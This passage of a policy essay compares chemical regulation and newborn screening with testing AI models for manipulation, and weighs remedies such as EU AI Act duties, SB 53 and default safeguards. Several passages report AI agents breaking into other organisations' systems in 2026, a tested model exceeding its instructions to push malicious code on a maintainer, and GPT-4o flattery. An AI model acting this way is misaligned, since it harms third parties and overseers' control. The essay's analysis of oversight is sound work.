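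Under the voluntary High Production Volume Challenge programme, companies agreed to provide data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. By 2006 the industry had still not agreed to provide data for more than 200 high-volume chemicals.

Other evidence came from lawsuits. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon and had known since 1981 that it could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. In 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's accusation that it had failed to report such findings. People living near its West Virginia plant had also sued, and their settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 residents. Scientists used the study to establish probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

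The EPA later tried to use its old powers more vigorously. Between 2009 and 2013 it required tests of 34 chemicals, and it planned to require tests of 23 more. But GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found that a test rule could take three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to run the tests.

Congress changed the law in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. J. J. Keller's *Testing, orders, or consent agreements* explains that the EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, as well as by making a rule or negotiating an agreement with the companies. In January 2021 it ordered tests of nine chemicals whose risks it was evaluating. The act also dropped the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome remedy, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies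 still imported.

The results are mixed, because the agency now lacks staff and time more than legal authority. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing new and existing chemicals since 2016, and attributed some of the delay to gaps in workforce planning. Companies said the delays had damaged relations with customers and put new chemicals at a disadvantage, according to Manufacturing Dive. One manufacturer was unsure what to submit because the guidance dated from 1997.

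The European Union took the opposite approach in its REACH law, which came into force in 2007. Its principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety information before selling it, and larger tonnages require more information. Regulators don't have to show grounds for concern first. EU lawmakers phased in the requirement for existing chemicals over eleven years, and by the last deadline in 2018 companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

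That is around a hundred times as many chemicals as the EPA had required companies to test by 2006, but the comparison overstates the difference in testing. REACH allows companies to fill gaps with data on similar substances, so a registration may involve few new tests. German authorities who checked the files for the highest-volume chemicals found that about a third did not meet the requirements. EU lawmakers later raised from 5% to 20% the share of files that the chemicals agency must check.

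The American case only partly meets the trap conditions. Tests and controls would have been worthwhile for some of the 62,000 chemicals, though nobody could say in advance which ones. But missing evidence was only one obstacle to a response. The EPA had plenty of evidence about asbestos and still lost in court. DuPont kept its evidence about PFOA to itself, which is commercial reluctance rather than the neglect loop. Outside evidence arrived, but often decades after exposure began.

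The main difference between AI and chemicals is that AI changes faster. PFOA is the same substance today as it was in 1981, so a study of it stays useful. If the EPA's old procedure had applied to AI, a rule proposed when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 would have produced test results between 2029 and 2031. That is more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

A duty to supply data also works better where scientists agree on the tests. A chemical company can commission standard toxicity studies from a laboratory, but methods for measuring manipulation are new, and Google DeepMind still calls its own approach exploratory. However, a regulator of advanced AI would have to deal with a few dozen models a year, compared with 62,000 substances for chemicals.

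### Newborn screening

In many countries, hospitals take a few drops of blood from each newborn's heel, and a laboratory tests the blood for rare diseases that do less damage if doctors treat them early. The practice began in the 1960s with phenylketonuria, which causes severe intellectual disability unless the child follows a special diet.

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles for deciding when to screen people for a disease, written by the British health official J. M. G. Wilson and the Swedish chemist Gunnar Jungner. One principle is that there should be an accepted treatment, for humane as well as economic reasons. A positive result tells parents that their apparently healthy baby has a grave disease. If doctors can do nothing about it, the family may gain nothing and lose the months in which they would not have known.

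For some rare diseases, however, such as spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), this principle delays the search for a treatment. Babies with SMA lack a working copy of the SMN1 gene, and without it the nerve cells that control their muscles die. Without treatment, babies with the most common severe form never learn to sit, and most die or need permanent help with breathing before they are two.

Much of the nerve damage happens before anyone notices symptoms, so a drug is most likely to work in babies who still look healthy. Doctors can find most of those babies only by screening, but the Wilson and Jungner criteria require an accepted treatment before screening starts. Without screening, a company would have to test its drug mainly on babies who were already ill, in whom even a good drug might seem to have little effect.

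One trial tested the drug nusinersen in infants who already had symptoms. About half of the treated babies gained some motor skills, compared with none in the control group, but only 8% could sit by themselves. Another trial, called NURTURE, gave the drug to 25 babies before they had symptoms, starting within six weeks of birth. By about age three, all were alive, all had learned to sit and 22 could walk without help. NURTURE had no control group, and some of its participants had a genetic make-up that predicts milder disease, but the difference is too large for that to explain most of it.

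The researchers found many of these babies without general screening, because an older brother or sister had the disease. This gave trials a small number of early cases, but only from families that already had a sick child.

Pilot programmes provided more evidence. In Taiwan, doctors began offering a genetic test for SMA in 2014 and had screened about 120,000 newborns by 2016. Seven had the disease. In New York, researchers began a pilot at a few hospitals in January 2016, almost a year before American regulators approved nusinersen. Of the parents they asked, 93% consented. Among the first 3,826 babies they found one with SMA, whose genes predicted the severe form. She entered NURTURE at 15 days old, and at age one she was meeting all developmental milestones.

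The pilots were consistent with the rule that screening requires a treatment. They were research with consent, and a baby who tested positive could join a trial, so families had a possible response, though not yet an accepted treatment. The screening showed that laboratories could find these babies reliably, and the trials showed what early treatment could do for them. In 2018 the US health secretary added SMA to the federal list of recommended newborn screenings, and by early 2024 every state screened for it.

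SMA mostly fits the trap conditions. Testing and treatment were very worthwhile together, and missing evidence was the main reason states did not screen. The third condition, that nobody else would supply the evidence, held only partly. Affected families provided some of it, and drug companies had a strong motive to collect more, since nusinersen went on sale at $750,000 for the first year of treatment.

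Krabbe disease is a harder case. Children with the disease lack an enzyme, so a toxic substance builds up and destroys the insulation around their nerves. In the infantile form, symptoms start in the first months of life, and most children die by about age two. In 2005 doctors at Duke University reported the results of transplanting stem cells from umbilical cord blood into babies with the disease. All 11 babies who received the transplant before symptoms appeared were alive about three years later, compared with 6 of the 14 who received it afterwards.

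New York started screening every newborn for Krabbe disease in 2006, without first running a pilot of the kind it later used for SMA. Over the next eight years the state screened nearly two million babies and found five with the infantile form. Three of them died, two from complications of a transplant and one without treatment. The other two survived a transplant but had moderate to severe developmental delays. Doctors also identified 46 children who had no symptoms but seemed to be at moderate or high risk of developing the disease later, and their families had to live with that uncertainty.

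The evidence was therefore disappointing, and it came slowly. At the rate found in Taiwan, two million births would have produced more than a hundred babies with SMA. Five cases in eight years were too few to show whether early transplants help. A federal advisory committee declined to recommend screening for Krabbe disease around 2010 and again, narrowly, in 2023. Meanwhile, researchers had found that measuring psychosine, the toxic substance that builds up, identifies babies with the infantile form much more accurately. With this second test available, the committee changed its mind, and the health secretary added infantile Krabbe disease to the list in 2024.

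It was uncertain from the start whether screening for Krabbe disease met the condition that a test and a response must be worthwhile together. Early transplant results suggested that it did, but New York's first eight years of screening suggested that it might not, at least with the tests of the time. Screening provided evidence that nobody else was collecting, but a few families suffered for it. A pilot with a planned date to review the results would probably have exposed fewer families to an unproven test.

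Newborn screening differs most from testing AI models in who is harmed by a bad result. A false alarm, or a positive result for an untreatable condition, harms the baby's family. When a developer tests an unreleased model for manipulation, the volunteers run a small risk, and a false alarm mainly harms the company. Wilson and Jungner's reason for insisting on a treatment first is therefore much weaker for AI, and a company has less excuse than a health service for demanding a finished safeguard before it runs a test.

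But newborn screening has advantages that AI developers lack. Babies with SMA are born every week, so a large enough pilot will find them, and doctors can identify the disease fairly clearly from the missing gene. A developer has only a handful of new models a year, and a model could score high for persuasion through honest argument as well as manipulation. The early trials of nusinersen also had a definite outcome to measure, which was whether a child learned to sit.

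## What breaks the loop

To break the neglect loop, someone has to test for a risk that has no planned response, find evidence of it without the developer's tests, or plan a response before there is evidence. Governments and developers have tried all three, but doing only one may not be enough. Outside researchers have found plenty of evidence on AI persuasion since 2025, and OpenAI still has no threshold for it.

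### Lists of risks fixed by law

If a law lists the domains that developers must assess, they have to assess each one even if nobody has planned a response to it. The European Union requires this for harmful manipulation, but California does not.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms that come with such models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice drafted by independent experts. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code, or in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

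The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these risks, requires signatories to always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of how people act or think, aimed at either a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition therefore covers a model that manipulates a few powerful people, a danger that measuring average shifts in opinion would not reveal.

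For each of the four risks, a signatory has to:

- write scenarios of how the harm could come about
- test the model with state-of-the-art methods
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
- describe the safeguards it would need at each tier
- hold the model back unless it judges the risk acceptable.

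The duty to define tiers and safeguards makes a company plan before it has seen an alarming result. Signatories must use tiers for the four listed risks, but may use other criteria for further risks they identify themselves if tiers don't suit those risks.

California chose a narrower list. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one in which a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

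- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model swindling people out of $1 billion by itself might count as one of the law's listed harms, because theft includes theft by false pretences. Someone using a model to manipulate an election would not. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but nobody has a duty to reconsider the list of harms.

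OpenAI wrote its May 2026 governance document to satisfy both the Californian and European laws. The document almost certainly includes manipulation because of the European law, since California's definition omits it and OpenAI's phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior" nearly matches the code's. The code therefore seems to have put manipulation back on one of OpenAI's lists, thirteen months after the company dropped it from its main framework.

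OpenAI has done much less about manipulation than the code requires, since it has published no tiers and given no estimate of the harm. The code accepts an estimate as simple as the word "moderate", so the difficulty of measuring manipulation is a weak excuse for not giving one. The published document is only a summary, and signatories must give the full version to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. That version might contain tiers, but then OpenAI would have had little reason to call its approach exploratory.

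Other companies can use *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, as a template. It defines tiers for all four risks and describes the safeguards that each tier requires. Defining a tier for manipulation is easier than finding a test that shows whether a model has reached it.

The AI Office could not compel anyone until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*), which covered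 cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Attention then shifted to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports another round of questions in November about how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. None of these reports lists manipulation among the subjects raised.

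Regulators also have too few experts. The experts who led work on the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Until it has enough people, the AI Office may also apply a decision-relevance rule, checking the domains where it already knows how it would respond.

### Exploratory categories with a deadline

A developer that isn't ready to set thresholds can add a risk domain provisionally and study the risk without first having proof of danger. Google DeepMind labeled misalignment exploratory in September 2025 and had made it part of a regular domain by April 2026, so a provisional risk can gain full status within a year. Manipulation got the same label at the same time and was still exploratory in April 2026.

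What keeps a category from staying exploratory forever is a rule about when and how it ends. The developer could publish:

- a date for the decision
- a result that would turn the category into a full domain
- a result that would close it
- the name of the person or panel that decides
- what happens if nobody decides by the date.

The last item is the most useful, because postponing is the easiest decision. If the domain became a full one by default, staff who opposed this would have to produce evidence, whereas letting it lapse by default would allow the people with the least interest in it to close it by doing nothing.

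OpenAI's Research Categories come closest to this design. Each has a potential response, and the Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews. But OpenAI has not set a date by which it must promote or drop a category, or a date for turning its exploratory approach to manipulation into tiers.

Both laws require companies to review their frameworks regularly, but only as a whole. Signatories to the European code must assess theirs at least every twelve months and look a year ahead. Large developers in California must review theirs every year and, if they change it materially, publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A company can meet either requirement without changing how its framework handles manipulation.

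The earlier example suggests how to decide when to test again. One clean result from the imperfect test lowers the estimated probability of danger from 5% to 1.2%, and the test isn't worth repeating until the estimate is above 1.7%. But each new model is more capable, so the estimate should rise with every release. If it rises by a third of a percentage point each time, the test is worth running again after two releases. It would therefore be a mistake for a review to close the domain permanently after one clean result.

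A review date can't make a risk measurable, so if nobody has a better test by then, the panel will probably extend the category. It would at least have to give a reason, which outsiders could compare with the reason it gave a year earlier.

### Testing by governments and other outsiders

Outsiders can supply evidence whether or not a developer has a plan. The British government has done the most to study persuasion. According to the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the institute's Human Influence team, which studies what AI models can get people to do, has run dozens of studies in two years with more than 80,000 participants. That total presumably includes the *Science* experiments.

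The institute also tests some models before release, but the published record does not show it measuring persuasion in those tests. It left persuasion out when it tested o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI. Adding it looks feasible, since the institute has the method and some early access. A developer would have to agree, because the institute has no regulation to enforce.

The AI Office has the power to demand access and is buying the expertise. In May 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth €9 million in six parts, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports. Harmful manipulation is one part. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors will:

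- hold workshops with the AI Office to work out risk scenarios and thresholds
- build evaluation tools that only the Commission has
- adapt existing public tests
- carry out more complex studies on request, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model)
- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

FAR.AI, which created the APE test, leads the group of contractors working on CBRN risk. It will also do red-teaming for the manipulation part, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

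The thresholds may turn out to be more valuable than the tests. If the AI Office decides what level of manipulation is unacceptable, a developer can no longer treat every result as inconclusive. Keeping the testing tools private prevents developers from training a model to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking them. The funding is modest. If the Commission divided the €9 million equally, which it may not have done, manipulation would get €1.5 million for everything on the list.

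The code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each of the four risks, and to give those evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption is more likely to apply in a new field such as manipulation, where few people have the expertise, than in cyberattack.

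The code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. That is four weeks, too short for an experiment that tests whether an effect lasts a month, as the *Science* experiments did.

Governments can neglect domains for the same reasons companies do. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that AI Office staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following frontier AI development. They recommended a separate foresight unit. Without one, a government programme will test the risks on its list well but will often miss risks that should be added.

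### A response that applies by default

A developer can also decide in advance what it will do if it doesn't know how dangerous a model is. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it added its biological safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. OpenAI has likewise treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. The developer then has a response ready before it has proof, and a new reason to test.

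In the earlier example, a company that ignores harm to other people has no reason to test, because finding a danger saves it nothing. A default requirement changes its costs. Suppose a regulator requires the safeguard, which costs 50, unless the model passes a test.

| Rule | Company's cost if it doesn't test | Company's cost with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| No default, and no action on results | 0 | 5 |
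| Safeguard required unless a test clears the model | 50 | 7.5 |

The 7.5 is the price of the test plus a 5% chance of having to pay for the safeguard. The company saves 42.5 by testing, even if it doesn't care about the public. The public gains as well. Without a test, the default would cost 50 to avert an expected harm of 40. With a test, the overall gain is 32.5.

However, a sham test that clears every model would cost the company only 5 and save it slightly more than an honest test would. So the default works only if someone other than the company judges whether a test is good enough to lift it.

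A "no data, no market" rule, like the EU's for chemicals, goes further by keeping a product off the market by default. The code of practice comes close because signatories must report their risk assessment to the AI Office before they put a model on the market, with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable.

The default may have to be a delay if the company has no safeguard, as with manipulation. A delay can also solve the problem of slow safeguards. Developing the safeguard before the test reduced the company's gain from 32.5 to 4, because it usually paid 30 for something it didn't need. If the company instead tests first and holds a dangerous model back while it builds the safeguard, it pays for the delay in only one case in twenty. Waiting is the better plan unless the delay would cost more than 570, which is about 70% of the harm at stake. (This counts the full harm,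 and the company pays for the delay itself while other people would suffer most of the harm.)

Defaults have two other weaknesses. They need a threshold, and OpenAI has none for manipulation, so its precaution doesn't protect anyone against that risk. They are also hard to remove. Anthropic kept its biological safeguards without compelling evidence that the risk was high. That may be right for biology, but a company that did the same in twenty unlikely domains would greatly burden its users for little added safety.

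A default therefore suits domains where someone can already describe a plausible route to severe harm. A milder default, such as releasing a model first to a small group of vetted users, could cover domains where the risk is less certain, with less burden.

### A reserved share for unplanned domains

A developer can set aside part of its testing effort for domains with no planned response. The pricing models showed why a little such experimentation is worthwhile. But in the earlier example, a test that nobody will act on loses 5, so setting aside effort would, on its own, only produce regular small losses.

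The remedy is to pair each cheap test with a rough response plan. This could be a single page covering what result would count as bad, who would decide what to do about it, which safeguard they would try first, and how long they would hold the release. Suppose the page costs 3 in staff time and gives the company an even chance of acting on a bad result. If the company acts, the perfect test is worth 37.5 before subtracting its price, as it was earlier.

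| Approach | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test with no plan | −5 | −5 |
| Test with a rough plan, first release | 0.5 × 37.5 − 5 − 3 | +10.75 |
| Test with the same plan, later releases | 0.5 × 37.5 − 5 | +13.75 |
| Test with a certain response | 37.5 − 5 | +32.5 |

The plan turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 10.75, even though it fails half the time. Over ten releases the gain is 134.5, compared with 325 for a company that always acts. The first test would still break even if the plan gave only a 21% chance of action, so even a very rough plan can be worth writing.

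The same arithmetic helps choose domains for the reserved share. With an even chance of action, the test and the plan together are worth their cost if the probability of danger exceeds about 2.1%. If the test cost 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be about 1.1%. A reserve should therefore start with cheap tests and with domains where somebody can give a reason to think the danger is more than remote. These figures assume a perfect test, but a cheap one will make mistakes.

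The calculation fails if the company can't build a safeguard, such as a filter, in time, even if it has written a plan for one. Holding the release is the one response that needs no preparation, so the plan should name the person who can order it.

This remedy is mostly untried, and few safety frameworks commit a developer to look for unknown risks. The European code requires signatories to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of assessing a risk they have already identified. The best precedent is Google DeepMind's 2024 research on manipulation, which no framework required and which led to a threshold a year later.

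Managers are likely to take from the testing reserve when a release is late, because nobody is waiting for the tests it holds. Giving the reserve its own budget, controlled by someone who isn't responsible for release dates, would make that harder. If the company published which domains it tested each year, outsiders could see whether the reserve had shrunk or gone to subjects that researchers enjoy and that already get attention.

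Easy tests also have limits. Counting a model's manipulative techniques takes little effort, but Akbulut and colleagues found the count a poor guide to how much the model influences people, so a useful test of persuasion still needs volunteers.

### Triggers from incidents and monitoring

Incidents give a company evidence that it didn't have to look for, and some rules require the company to act on it. Under the European code, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report soon after learning that its model was involved in serious harm.

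| Harm | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

Signatories must also reassess their framework early if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. For example, a company could have to reconsider its approach to manipulation after a user suffered serious mental harm. But the company has to act only once it learns that its model was involved, and victims of slow manipulation rarely complain.

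California's trigger is weaker. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only after injury, death or other harm. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm before the bill passed. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, which counts if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely, though deceiving the public does not count by itself.

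Monitoring could catch problems earlier. In July 2026 the AI Office and the signatories discussed how data on real-world use could support risk assessments alongside tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This data can trigger action only if the company decides beforehand what change would matter. When GPT-4o became overly flattering, testers' unease did not stop the release because no rule required anyone to consider it. A company that already estimates what share of users are emotionally attached to its chatbot could promise to run a study with volunteers if that share rose by half.

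Tests for one risk can also produce evidence about another. In the summer of 2026, a model that the AI Security Institute was testing on a cybersecurity task went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The incident is weak evidence of how persuasive the model was, but it shows one way persuasion could lead to a cyberattack, which threat models for either domain could include.

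Triggers have two limits that better design won't remove. They take effect after something has gone wrong, so they can protect only later victims. They also direct effort to the risks whose harm is easiest to see. The break-ins of 2026 led OpenAI to rewrite its framework and the AI Office to write to two companies, although cyberattack already had more tests and safeguards than manipulation. A developer or regulator that relied on incidents alone would widen the gap between visible and hidden risks.

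### The remedies compared

| Remedy | How it breaks the loop | Result for manipulation by late 2026 | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List fixed by law | Requires tests, tiers and safeguards without prior evidence | Domain is in the European code and OpenAI's governance document, but OpenAI has published no tiers | Companies comply on paper, or the list omits the risk |
| Exploratory category with a deadline | Commits a developer to study the risk before it has proof | Google DeepMind tests for it, but no deadline exists | Category stays exploratory |
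| Government and outside testing | Produces evidence without the developer's plan | Large British studies, and a European contract for tests | Evidence comes after release, or nobody acts on it |
| Default response | Sets a response for cases of doubt, and rewards testing | None at OpenAI, which has no threshold to apply it to | Weak test lifts the default |
| Reserved share with rough plans | Pays for tests where nobody has a full plan | Mostly untried | Managers spend the reserve on urgent work |
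| Incident and monitoring triggers | Turn evidence from use into a duty to act | Incidents have drawn attention to cyberattack instead | Hidden harm sets off no trigger |

Developers can apply some remedies themselves, while others require a law. A developer can start a reserved share or put a date on an exploratory category within weeks, but can drop either just as fast, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A law takes years to pass, but companies can't repeal it. Companies' early tests also give lawmakers something to require. The AI Office's contractors will adapt existing public tests, some of which exist only because researchers worked on manipulation before any law mentioned it.

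### Whether required tests become a formality

Critics of legal requirements can argue that a law can make a company run a test but can't make it want to know the answer. Some evidence supports this. About a third of the files that German authorities checked under the EU's chemicals law fell short of the requirements. OpenAI, too, seems to have listed manipulation as a domain mainly to satisfy a law. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

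A mediocre test can still be worth requiring. The imperfect test in the example costs 5 and wrongly flags one harmless model in ten. If the company adds the safeguard after every flag, the test pays for itself when it catches at least 26% of dangerous models. A company that runs the test without enthusiasm may well catch that many. But if the company ignores the result, even a test that catches every dangerous model loses money.

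The worst outcome is a bad test that people trust. Readers who believe a test catches 80% of dangerous models will lower their estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1% after a clean result. If the test actually catches none, their estimate should have stayed at 5%, and they may drop other precautions because of the error.

The European code gives some protection against this. Signatories' tests must be accurate, realistic and repeatable, and the testers must have suitable qualifications, such as three years' experience in the field. They must also try at least as hard as a malicious user would to bring out everything a model can do. A lazy test breaches these rules, but the rules only help if somebody notices. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, and the AI Office's private tests could provide some of that verification. The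 AI Office also understands the trade-off between making tests informative and avoiding excessive burden, because its staff helped to write the *Science* paper on proportionality by Mougan and colleagues, as the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes.

The exemption for "similarly safe" models is a more serious gap. A developer can compare a new model with one that was on the market before the code came out, as long as the developer has no reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable. GPT-4o is old enough to qualify, and its March 2025 version was among the most persuasive models in the *Science* experiments. The developer must show with at least a light test that the new model scores no higher than the old one on the same risk, so it still has to measure manipulation. But it could keep clearing new models by comparing them with an old one that nobody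 ever judged to be safe.

Publishing tests helps most, because outsiders can then point out their weaknesses, as FAR.AI did with Google DeepMind's release test. The code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it lets them remove commercially sensitive details. Critics may therefore learn less from a compulsory test than from the one Google DeepMind published voluntarily.
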